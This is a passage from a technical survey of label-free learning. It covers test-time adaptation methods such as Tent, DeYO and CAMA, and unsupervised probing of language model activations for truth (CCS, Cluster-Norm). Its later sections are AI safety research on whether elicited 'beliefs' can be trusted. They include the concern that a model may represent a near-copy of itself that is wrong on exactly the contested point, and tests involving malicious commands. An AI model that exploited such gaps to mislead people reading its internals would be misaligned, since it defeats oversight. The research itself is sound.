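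where μ limits how often an example is so close to another class that a permitted change would cross into it. For this formula, c also can't exceed 1 divided by the largest error rate in any class. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of each class, c = 9 and μ = 0, the error falls to at most 2.5%. With c = 3, the formula would guarantee no improvement.

Misleading features are a difficult case for this theory because they group the mistakes together. Suppose 20% of the unfavorable reviews on the second website are in capitals, and the source classifier labels all of these as favorable. These mistakes make up well under a third of the class. But if reviews in capitals form a separate cluster, the wrongly labeled ones have no correctly labeled neighbors of their own class. Their expansion factor is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Treating each review as a neighbor of its lowercase copy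 could connect the clusters, but the developer would first have to know that capitalization is irrelevant.

*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021) uses a similar condition for domains that contain different kinds of examples. For instance, labels can spread from source photographs of dogs to target photographs of Labradors eating meat if the two sets are close enough to form one connected group. Like Wei and colleagues' theorem, this result describes the best solution to the training problem but doesn't show whether training will reach it.

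### Without a source classifier

Chen and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to a label-free probe, which has no source classifier to start from. The theorem requires a starting weight of at least 0.5 on the signal, but the probe starts with random weights, which are nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

The theorem also assumes that the spurious feature is Gaussian noise in the target domain. Capitals and ordinary type form two separate groups instead.

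Wei and colleagues also prove a theorem for training without a source classifier. It assumes that sets containing up to half of a class expand by a factor of more than 1, and that the classes are large enough and well separated. The method picks the classifier that most consistently gives neighbors the same label while using every class often enough. Under these assumptions, it recovers the true classes with few errors, but it doesn't determine which name belongs to which class.

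But in the theorem, the true classes are whichever ones satisfy the conditions. In the film-review example with round clouds, typeface can satisfy them but sentiment can't, for the same reason that the cluster assumption held only for typeface. So the theorem would guarantee that the method finds typeface.

### Confident mistakes in practice

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers reduce bias by self-training on large, diverse unlabeled datasets. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) give a reason for caution. They studied a strong pretrained model that learns from a weaker model's labels. With enough of these labels, the strong model always improved on the weak one if the minority group, such as birds against an unusual background, made up the same share of the labeled and unlabeled data. The gain shrank as the two shares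 diverged, and could disappear.

More diverse unlabeled data can create this difference. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' classifier revises its own labels after every step, while Liu and colleagues' strong model learns from another model's labels. When the strong model failed to improve, it helped to retrain the model on the examples it was most confident about.

Other experiments showed that the examples a classifier is confident about can themselves be the problem. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested Tent, a standard method that minimizes entropy while a classifier is in use, on two datasets with strong spurious correlations. The worst group is the combination of class and spurious feature on which the classifier is least accurate.

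| Dataset | Average accuracy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 63.4% → 57.1% | 20.1% → 9.8% |
| Birds on land or water backgrounds | 83.2% → 83.0% | 64.9% → 54.1% |

On the bird photographs, average accuracy reflects little of the harm from self-training. Within the worst group, the quarter of images with the lowest-entropy (most confident) predictions also had the lowest accuracy, so training only on the most confident predictions would not have helped. Maps of which parts of an image influenced the prediction showed that confident mistakes depended more on the background, while confident correct answers depended more on the bird.

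The same paper derives a condition for when a single example does harm. Let v(x) be the example's features, ŷ its predicted label (+1 or −1), and D the difference between the average features of the two true classes in the target data. For a linear classifier, an entropy step on the example brings the average scores of the two classes closer together if

ŷ v(x)·D < 0

Suppose an image has a value of 0.6 for shape and 0.9 for background, the classifier predicts +1, and D is 0.3 for shape and −0.4 for background. The result is 0.18 − 0.36 = −0.18, so the example is harmful however confident the prediction is. If background were unrelated to the class, its entry in D would be 0 and the result would be +0.18. A correlation that reverses in the new domain is therefore more harmful than one that disappears, and Chen and colleagues analyzed the case where it disappears.

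Entropy minimization can work even when starting accuracy is low. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) reports an experiment that removed every image the classifier initially got right, so the error rate started at 100%. Entropy minimization still worked largely as well as before. Early in adaptation, it moved the activations of the new images toward the average activations of the classes in the training data. This suggests that the network can still represent the right class when its top answer is wrong. With longer training, the activations formed separate clusters that drifted away from those averages, and accuracy fell.

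## Why can equally confident classifiers differ so much after test-time adaptation?

Researchers can use test-time adaptation to check directly how well low entropy predicts accuracy. They can adapt the same trained classifier to the same images several times, then compare the results using labels withheld during adaptation. Most of this work builds on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021.

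### How Tent works

Tent starts with a trained image classifier and changes only its normalization layers. For each feature x, such a layer computes

y = γ × (x − mean)/(standard deviation) + β

where γ and β are numbers learned in training. Unlabeled images arrive in batches, often of 64. For each batch, Tent does the following:

1. It recomputes every layer's mean and standard deviation from the new images.
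2. It classifies the images and computes the average entropy of the predictions.
3. It changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers this entropy, and leaves all other weights alone.
4. It keeps the new values for the next batch.

Early gains from test-time adaptation were large. ImageNet-C contains photographs from 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that Tent raised a standard network's average accuracy from 18.0% to 43.1% at the most severe level of damage. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of lowering entropy from the effect of recomputing the means and standard deviations.

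*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists three common conditions in which Tent fails: mixed kinds of image damage, very small batches, and classes that arrive in uneven proportions. A single image gives a poor estimate of the mean that batch normalization uses, so for small batches researchers use networks whose normalization layers don't depend on the rest of the batch. This helps, but not always. On one such network, adapting to one image at a time lowered average accuracy from 30.6% to 24.7%, and accuracy on foggy images fell from 33.6% to 2.0%.

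### Five runs with the same entropy

Shamsi and colleagues adapted the same classifier to photographs with zoom blur in five separate runs, one image at a time. They used DeYO, a 2024 refinement of Tent that adapts only to selected images. Only the random seed differed between runs. The seed presumably affects the order of the images and DeYO's random alterations to them.

| Final entropy | Accuracy |
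|---|---|
| 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 0.244 | 37.5% |
| 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 0.249 | 32.9% |

A prediction that puts about 93% on one class and 7% on another has an entropy of 0.245. All five classifiers were therefore very confident, but all were wrong more often than right. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have selected the second-least accurate one. On at least 12% of the images, the best run was right and the worst run was wrong.

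The runs moved γ and β in similar directions. Each run ended about 0.92 from the original values, and pairs of runs ended about 0.51 apart on average, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.85 between their movements. If the directions had been unrelated, the pairs would have ended about 1.3 apart. Fairly small differences in the weights were therefore enough to change accuracy by 12 points.

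Zoom blur was an extreme case. The standard deviation of DeYO's accuracy on this network was 4.8 points for zoom blur and at most 1.7 for the other 14 kinds of damage. Every run also beat the unadapted classifier, which got 27.1% right. But a user could not have identified zoom blur as the exception from the entropy.

### Keeping several copies

The remedy that Shamsi and colleagues propose is to adapt three copies of the normalization parameters at once and combine the predictions. The copies share the rest of the network. Training minimizes

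(average entropy loss of the copies) + λ × (a penalty for being too similar)

The researchers tried several penalties. One rewards copies for giving different predictions, and another pushes their parameters apart. A third looks at how each copy's entropy would change if the pixels changed, and penalizes copies that are sensitive to the same changes. (The paper prints this last penalty with a minus sign, which would reward similarity, but the accompanying text describes the opposite.)

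| Method | Zoom blur | Average over 15 kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.1% | 29.9% |
| One copy (DeYO) | 38.4% | 60.6% |
| Three copies, no penalty | 47.2% | 62.2% |
| Three copies, parameters pushed apart | 51.3% | 62.9% |
| Three copies, different pixel sensitivities | 50.7% | 63.1% |
| Three copies, different predictions | 54.8% | 63.4% |

Even without a penalty, the three copies did better on zoom blur than the best of the five single runs. Also training on flipped versions of each image raised the pixel-sensitivity method to 60.2% on zoom blur and 64.7% on average. This takes roughly three times the computation. The researchers also chose λ partly by performance, which a user without labels could not measure.

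Combining adapted copies helps when they make different mistakes. If three classifiers are each right 70% of the time on a two-class problem and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, but it stays at 70% if they all make the same mistakes. The copies failed together in one experiment with a different network, where foggy images arrived with very uneven class proportions. The network got 33.6% right without adaptation, 1.0% with one adapted copy and 1.4% with three. The best penalty raised accuracy only to 15.8%.

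It is less clear whether several copies protect against a wrong split. On the datasets from the previous section, average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.3% for the colored digits and from 86.5% to 89.2% for the birds. Shamsi and colleagues don't report accuracy for the worst group, which Tent harmed most. Their copies also include DeYO's protection against misleading backgrounds, which may account for some of the improvement.

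### How an initial imbalance grows

Collapse is the most extreme way for confident classifiers to differ. Nielen and colleagues trace it to an imbalance that exists before adaptation. Their tumor classifier collapsed at one new hospital but not at another, although about half of the images at each hospital showed tumors.

| New hospital | Labeled as tumors before adaptation | After |
|---|---|---|
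| Hospital 4 | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 5 | 15.0% | 0.0% |

The same objective corrected a moderate imbalance but turned a severe one into collapse. A different scanner or stain shifts the images' activations, and some tumor images cross the boundary into the region for normal tissue. Tent leaves the final classifier unchanged, so it moves the activations rather than the boundary. Similar images get similar gradients, so if most images in a mixed group are on the normal side, the update pulls the whole group further that way, and the next update starts from a greater imbalance.

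Their remedy, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction, weights each image's entropy by

1 / (K × share of images predicted to be in its class)

where K is the number of classes. At Hospital 5, an image labeled normal starts with a weight of 1/(2 × 0.85) = 0.59 and one labeled as a tumor with a weight of 3.33. Each group then contributes half of the total weight. A running average keeps track of the shares from batch to batch.

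Across all pairs of hospitals, Tent raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) only from 87.4% to 87.9%, because it collapsed to about 50% on many pairs. The weighted version reached 96.5% and never collapsed, but it relies on the classes appearing roughly equally often over time. When ImageNet-C images arrived with very uneven class proportions, a version with a short running average reached 42.2% on one network, compared with 53.0% for plain Tent.

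This method does not protect against a wrong split that is evenly balanced. In the film-review example, the capitals probe puts 500 reviews in each group, so every weight is 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, and the method becomes ordinary entropy minimization.

### When every prediction is the same

*CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) studies collapse in models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its activations with those of short texts naming each class. Damaging the images makes their activations more alike. In one test with noisy images, the average cosine similarity between image activations rose from 0.79 to 0.92. If all the activations point in nearly the same direction, the model assigns every image to the class whose text is closest to that direction.

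Lowering entropy then makes matters worse. If every image in a batch ranks the same class first, the average probability of that class is at least

e^(−average entropy)

When a classifier's average entropy is 0.5 nats, its most likely class gets at least 61% of the probability on average, and at 0.1 nats it gets at least 90%.

Their main theorem covers the limiting case in which every image in a batch gets exactly the same prediction p. Let π be an estimate of how common each class is. The theorem concerns the loss

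H(p) + λ × Σ p_k ln(p_k / π_k)

The sum over the classes measures how far the prediction is from π. With λ = 0 (pure entropy minimization), every optimal solution puts all the probability on one class. With λ above 1, the only optimal solution gives every class some probability.

For example, let π be 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes. With λ = 0, the loss reaches its minimum of 0 only when all the probability is on one class. With λ = 2, putting all the probability on the first class gives a loss of 1.02, while probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 give the minimum loss of 0.65.

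The theorem assumes that all the images receive identical predictions. Without this assumption, a classifier that confidently gives every image its correct class also has zero entropy. The theorem therefore shows only that entropy minimization can't recover once the predictions have become identical, not that it must collapse. The usual balance term doesn't help at that point either, because the mutual information is zero for any prediction that all the images share.

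The proposed method, CAMA, estimates π from how the model ranks the classes for each image in the first few batches. It ignores the probabilities because the damage has already distorted them. On a ten-class dataset, Tent made CLIP collapse under some kinds of damage. In those cases, Tent put 80.1% of the images in one class and lowered accuracy from 43.7% to 23.1%, while CAMA put 12.6% in the largest class and reached 70.2%. Confidence was still useful, because average accuracy on all 15 kinds of damage fell from 79.5% to 65.4% when the researchers removed the mutual-information term and kept only the alignment with π.

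CAMA's guarantee concerns how often each class appears, not which images belong to it. If half the photographs in a set show waterbirds and half have water in the background, a classifier that sorts by background predicts both classes in the right proportions. Kang and Guo tested CAMA on damaged images, not on datasets with a misleading feature.

### An extra layer that absorbs shortcuts

*ZeroSiam* proposes a remedy that doesn't require an estimate of class proportions. The network computes an image's activations once and makes two predictions from them. For the first, the activations go directly to the original classifier. For the second, they pass through an extra linear layer before reaching the same classifier. Adaptation lowers the entropy of the second prediction and penalizes its distance from the first, which the update treats as fixed. The extra layer initially leaves the activations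 unchanged, so the two predictions start out identical.

The idea is that a single linear layer learns shortcuts, such as inflating all the scores or favoring one class, faster than the rest of the network. The two predictions then move apart and the penalty grows. In experiments, the linear layer changed faster when the classes arrived in more uneven proportions. On snowy images, Tent's scores grew rapidly, while ZeroSiam's grew slowly and leveled off.

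The loss alone does not prevent collapse. If both predictions assign all probability to the same class for every image, their entropy and the distance between them are both zero. Protection against collapse comes from how training proceeds, and the paper's theorem gives assumptions under which training settles at an entropy above zero.

A misleading feature may be as easy for a linear layer to learn as the correct class. In the film-review example, sentiment and capitals are each a single direction in the activations, so nothing makes the extra layer absorb one and leave the other. ZeroSiam may therefore not prevent a wrong split, even if it protects against inflated scores and a dominant class.

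### Confident images that do harm

DeYO, the method proposed in *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, addresses the wrong split directly. It tries to skip the harmful images described in the previous section, which bring the average scores of the two classes closer together. A short calculation shows why low entropy does not rule them out. For a linear classifier with weights w, features v and score z = w·v, a small step of size η that lowers the entropy changes the weights by

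η × z p(1 − p) × v

If D is the difference between the average features of the two classes, the gap between their average scores is w·D. The step changes that gap by

η × z p(1 − p) × (v·D)

The condition from the previous section follows because the sign of z is the predicted label and p(1 − p) is always positive. Confidence affects the size of the change but not whether it helps or harms.

Computing D requires the true labels, so DeYO uses a substitute. It cuts the image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape but preserves most local colors and textures. It then measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If a classifier gives a photograph a 95% probability of showing a waterbird and the shuffled version still gets 90%, the prediction probably depends on the water. A drop to 40% would mean it depends on the bird's shape.

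DeYO adapts only to images whose predictions have low entropy and whose predicted class loses enough probability when the image's patches are shuffled. It gives more weight to images with larger drops. Shuffling patches worked better than shuffling individual pixels or covering the center of the image.

The table shows accuracy for the worst combination of class and misleading feature. SAR and EATA are earlier methods meant to stabilize Tent, partly by skipping high-entropy images.

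| Method | Colored digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 20.1% | 64.9% |
| Tent | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| SAR | 12.4% | 53.4% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 52.4% |
| DeYO | 67.4% | 73.9% |

SAR and EATA reduced worst-group performance on both datasets, even though SAR was designed to prevent collapse. These methods skip uncertain images, which leaves the confident mistakes in place. Chen and colleagues' theorem excludes this problem because it applies only to classifiers that barely use the misleading feature before adaptation.

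DeYO succeeds because it adds information that entropy lacks, namely that the right answer depends on shape. It doesn't require knowing what the misleading feature is, because the same test catches reliance on color, water or anything else that survives the shuffling. For the film reviews, one could scramble the letters within each word, which would destroy the opinion but leave the capitals. A probe that remained just as confident would not be detecting sentiment.

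DeYO's assumption that object shape is informative can also be wrong for a task. Nielen and colleagues applied DeYO to tissue images from four kinds of cancer, where the outline of a single object may matter less. It lowered one network's balanced accuracy from 86.6% to 76.1% but raised another's from 87.1% to 87.9%. They did not test whether the shape assumption caused the drop.

DeYO also doesn't reliably prevent collapse. When a network adapted to foggy images one at a time, DeYO's accuracy averaged 20.7% across runs, with a standard deviation of 26.8 points. This wide spread suggests that some runs collapsed while others did well.

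### Gains that later reverse

Two classifiers can also differ because one has adapted for longer. Lowering entropy sometimes helps and sometimes harms, a puzzle that Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues called the "entropy enigma" in 2024. The late drift they found, described in the previous section, explains how adaptation can go wrong after a good start, while the initial imbalance described by Nielen and colleagues explains how it can go wrong from the beginning.

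Late failures are easy to miss because researchers often report online accuracy, which averages over the predictions made during adaptation. Suppose a classifier gets 60% right on the first four-fifths of the images, then 1% right on the rest. Its online accuracy is 48%, which looks like an improvement if the unadapted classifier gets 40%. To catch such failures, Nielen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the medical images and tested the classifier on them only after adaptation had finished.

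Many experiments also restore the original classifier before each new kind of damage, which erases any drift. Kang and Guo ran several methods through all 15 kinds of damage without restoring the classifier. Tent and two newer methods lost between 10% and 52% of accuracy compared with the usual procedure. On the ten-class dataset, CAMA stayed within 0.6 points of its usual result.

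## What extra information picks out the right split, and how can a wrong one be noticed?

A confidence objective can't distinguish the target from a distractor that divides the data just as cleanly, so every remedy has to add information from another source. Adapting several copies of a classifier produces more candidates but gives no reason to prefer one of them. The most direct information to add is a set of correct answers.

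### A few trusted labels

Suppose a search returns the right split along with 128 wrong ones. A wrong split that is unrelated to the target matches each label half the time, so it matches all n labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. If all 128 are unrelated to the target, an average of 128/2ⁿ wrong splits will match every label. If each wrong split instead agrees with the target on 90% of questions, the average is 128 × 0.9ⁿ.

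| Agreement of each wrong split with the target | 10 labels | 14 labels | 50 labels | 90 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.008 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 45 | 29 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 116 | 111 | 77 | 52 |

These figures assume that the user draws the questions at random, that one match doesn't make another more likely, that every label is correct, and that someone has already named the two groups in each split. Without names, an unrelated split can match the labels either way round, which doubles the figures in the first row. The 128 splits don't have to be independent, because their averages add up regardless.

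The figures also assume that the right candidate makes no mistakes. A probe that is right on 80% of questions would match all 14 labels only 4% of the time, so keeping the candidate with the most matches works better than requiring a perfect score. With 50 labels, this probe would match about 40, and the chance that any of the 128 unrelated splits does as well is about 0.15%. But a distractor that agrees with the target on 90% of questions would match about 45. A probe that follows this distractor perfectly would therefore be chosen over the 80% probe, and collecting more labels would make that result more certain.

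Systematic label errors have a similar effect. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the best candidate still tends to score highest, but labels that reflect shared misconceptions favor a probe that detects what people commonly believe.

A user can save labels by labeling only questions on which the candidates disagree, and finding these questions takes no labels. If each question divides the remaining candidates in half, about seven labels can reduce 128 candidates to one. However, these may be the hardest questions to label. In a post about their 2023 experiments, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an advanced model also represents an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong about exactly the point in question. That agent's beliefs could match the truth on every question the user can label.

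### Removing a distractor before the search

If the user knows that capitals are a distractor, they can subtract the average activations separately for reviews in capitals and reviews in ordinary type. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a method that does something similar without knowing what the distractor is:

1. Record the activations for both members of every contrast pair, as for CCS.
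2. Average the two members of each pair, which gives one point per question.
3. Group these points with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and does not need to know how many there are.
4. Within each group, center and rescale the texts that end with the first answer, then do the same for those that end with the second.
5. Train CCS or another label-free probe on the result.

In the earlier example with random added words, the gap between the two members of a pair was 12 with "Banana" and 6 with "Shed", so subtracting the overall average left a difference between the two kinds of prompt that was larger than the difference due to truth. If the clusters separate the two kinds of prompt, Cluster-Norm subtracts 12 in one cluster and 6 in the other, so only the difference due to truth remains.

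The researchers repeated several of Farquhar and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B. They centered the test data in the ordinary way, so the probes had to work without the clusters. The statements in the last two rows often involve common misconceptions and have no added distractor.

| Test | CCS | CCS with Cluster-Norm | Principal component | Principal component with Cluster-Norm | Probe trained with labels |
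|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word added | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Professor prompt | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

Cluster-Norm recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to the random words, but it made no difference when there was no distractor to remove. The probe trained with labels did equally well with both prompts, so the professor prompt seems to have made truth more prominent without making it easier to extract. The results on five other models were broadly similar. The gains were smaller in the test with Alice's opinion, where Cluster-Norm made the probes worse on one of the models, Phi-2.

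Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain from Cluster-Norm on math problems in which a professor endorsed one of the two solutions. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that each endorsement mentioned a different number, so the prompts may not have formed clean clusters.

The method can also remove the truth signal. It assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth, which Laurito and colleagues say seems to hold in practice but may need more study. In the film-review example, both members of a pair contain the same review, so their average may well reflect whether it is favorable. If the clusters separate favorable from unfavorable reviews, then in the favorable cluster every text that ends with "positive" is true and every text that ends with "negative" is false. Centering the two kinds of text separately then removes the truth signal completely.

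A distractor correlated with the target causes a milder version of the problem. If 80% of the reviews in capitals are favorable, centering within that cluster lowers the variance of the truth differences from 4 to 2.56. Truth is then less prominent, but each difference still has the correct sign.

### Conditions that truth should satisfy

Another kind of remedy adds logical facts about truth. CCS already uses the fact that two opposite answers can't both be right. The original proposal also used compound statements to tell which of the two groups was the true one. Joining a statement from each group with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one.

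The same compounds could rule out some distractors. For example, joining "a cat is a mammal" and "Rome is in Spain" with "and" makes a false statement, while joining them with "or" makes a true one. A truth probe would separate these two compounds, but a probe that detects statements about animals would probably group them together, because both mention a cat. The user would also need to join statements from the same group, in case the probe reacts to the words "and" and "or" themselves.

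Conditions can also link more than two answers. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used the fact that a math problem has only one correct number. For each problem, they took the solution the model scored highest. If its score was above zero, they labeled it and any others with the same number as true. They labeled the rest false.

They combined consistency conditions like these with bootstrapped prompting, in which the model's earlier labels serve as worked examples. Across their main datasets, the combination recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. But a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of it, perhaps because any examples make the task clearer to the model. The results are good evidence that simple methods can work in easy cases. However,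 the datasets had no distractor more salient than truth, so the results don't show that consistency conditions would overcome one.

One of the supposedly label-free conditions used correct labels. For TruthfulQA, the consistency rule required two answers to the same question to get the same predicted label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. One question asked for the largest European city that does not host the national government. Under the rule, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg had to be either all right or all wrong. They can't all be the largest, so they must all be wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues took the rule from the experiments on internal coherence maximization (ICM), so ICM's high accuracy on that dataset also benefited from correct labels.

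Paraphrases add a different fact, that rewording a statement should not change whether it is true. EleutherAI wrote each statement in several ways and penalized differences between the scores of the versions:

penalty = average over statements of Var(scores of the versions)

If each film review appears once in capitals and once in ordinary type, a probe that scores the two versions +3 and −3 by typeface has a penalty of 9, while a sentiment probe has none. Paraphrases can also remove features of wording that nobody has thought to list, as long as the versions vary in them. Features of meaning, such as political leaning or pleasantness, cannot be removed this way.

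In tests on the Alice-and-Bob models, all the effects were small. EleutherAI concluded that the paraphrase penalty "might be slightly useful". The user still needed labels to decide which end of the resulting direction meant "true".

The main objection to all these conditions is that other belief systems can satisfy them too. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, a 2022 post, raised this objection against CCS. Farquhar and colleagues estimate a 70% chance that consistency-based methods in general won't directly help to implement alignment strategies, and a chance of over 95% that CCS won't.

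Their direct evidence about simulated beliefs is weaker than these numbers suggest. They built a dataset of statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for CCS probes that had learned those beliefs. They mostly found inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They suggested several explanations, including a bug in their code and a model too weak to detect the pattern, but still thought their hypothesis was probably right. The objection is logically convincing, but it is unclear how often a search would find another agent's beliefs.

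### Labels from easier tasks and ensembles of probes

People who can't label hard questions can often label easy ones. Mallen and colleagues had shown that probes trained this way could recover correct answers to harder questions. Canavan and colleagues tested whether easy labels could also help a label-free search avoid distractors. Using the labeled number comparisons as the easy task, they tried three approaches:

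- **Combined training:** one probe minimizes the CCS loss on the hard task plus the cross-entropy on the easy one.
- **Consensus:** an ensemble adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which are either random directions or leading principal components. Each new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise.
- **Easy-task weighting:** a similar ensemble weights each probe in proportion to exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1], using its AUROC on the number comparisons.

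With the last rule, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times as much weight as one with 0.5.

The best result came from the political statements, where only ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness more closely than political leaning. But these ensembles did not avoid the distractor in the news comments, and none of the three approaches solved the problem of rare malicious commands.

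Canavan and colleagues also tried rescaling the probes in an ensemble so that those with the widest range of scores wouldn't dominate. This lowered performance on the math problems with a professor's endorsement. In preliminary experiments, adding other kinds of easy labeled data to the number comparisons made little difference to performance.

A simple calculation suggests why easy labels may not be enough. Statements about numbers have no political leaning, so a probe with the score

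z = truth + 3 × leaning

classifies all of them correctly. The easy labels give training no reason to reduce the weight on leaning, while the confidence part of the loss on political statements rewards it. Labels from an easier task can rule out only the distractors that vary in that task. Consensus has a different weakness, because it amplifies whatever most of the probes have in common, which could be the distractor.

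### What a user can check without target labels

A user without labels for the target can still check for signs that the split is wrong. Each check is better at exposing a bad split than at confirming a good one.

| Check | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add a known distractor at random and see whether the split follows it | The target does not outweigh that distractor | The split may follow something even more prominent |
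| Repeat the search with other starting weights and prompts | Conflicting splits can't all be right | Every run may follow the same distractor |
| Compare the split with known attributes, such as length, source and topic | The probe may have found one of these instead | The probe may follow an attribute nobody recorded |
| Include questions that have no answer | High confidence does not imply knowledge | The answers to ordinary questions may still be wrong |

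For the first check, the user should add the distractor at random so that it is unrelated to everything else. The split should then match the distractor about 50% of the time. With 1,000 texts, chance typically moves the match rate by only about 1.6 percentage points, so a match of 60% would be a clear warning. But a probe that already follows capitals could pass if the capitals are more prominent than the added word. The user should therefore try several additions, including ones that could plausibly influence an answer, such as a professor's endorsement.

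Repeated runs can put an upper limit on accuracy. When two probes disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on a fraction q of the questions, their average accuracy is therefore at most

(1 + q)/2

Two probes that agree on 60% of questions can't average more than 80% accuracy. If they agree on every question, the limit is 100%, which gives no information about their accuracy. Checking for stable results would not have revealed the failure in Farquhar and colleagues' test with Alice's stated opinion, because the CCS probes consistently followed that opinion.

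A good result on one model may not apply to another. Laurito and colleagues used Mistral-7B to repeat the test in which Alice avoids the answer "company". None of the CCS probes followed her, and most were highly accurate, whereas almost half had followed her on Chinchilla. This is encouraging, because the same prompt lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B's own answers on these texts from 96% to 39%. The researchers think the probes probably differed because Chinchilla, with ten times as many parameters, represents Alice's view more clearly. If so, a method could pass this test on a smaller model and still fail on a larger one.

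Comparing the split with known attributes is easy, but a match can be misleading. With 100 texts and 100 irrelevant attributes, the closest match would probably exceed 60% by chance. An attribute can also match because it is related to the target, as exclamation marks may be in favorable reviews. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute some of the poor results on malicious commands to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a split by length would not have separated them, but a user could have noticed it without knowing which sequences were malicious. It is harder to check for patterns nobody has thought of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of questions that happen to begin with either "What" or "Why".

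Questions with no correct answer can show what a method relies on when the target doesn't apply. In the mixture of math solutions and political value judgments, bootstrapped prompting ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers as correct. It still ranked the math solutions well, so a method that does badly on unanswerable questions may still be right about the others. After such a result, though, the user can't rely on the method's confidence to tell the two kinds of question apart.

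Methods that work in stages also need a rule for when to stop. When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM's results on choosing the better of two responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. They could see the peak only because they had the correct labels.

A low loss, even on new data, is weak evidence that a split is right, because a more salient distractor can have a lower loss than the target. Agreement between two label-free methods is also weak evidence, because both may make the same mistake, as principal component analysis and k-means did on the reviews with random words added.

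Even methods that look quite different may have this problem. Shrivastava and colleagues tested a probe based on ICM's idea that labels should predict one another, and it did about as well as CCS. In hindsight, they found this unsurprising because both methods favor splits with a wide margin. Agreement between two methods, such as a label-free probe and a probe trained on an easier task, would be more informative if they relied on different information and the user had reason to think that the same distractor would not affect both.
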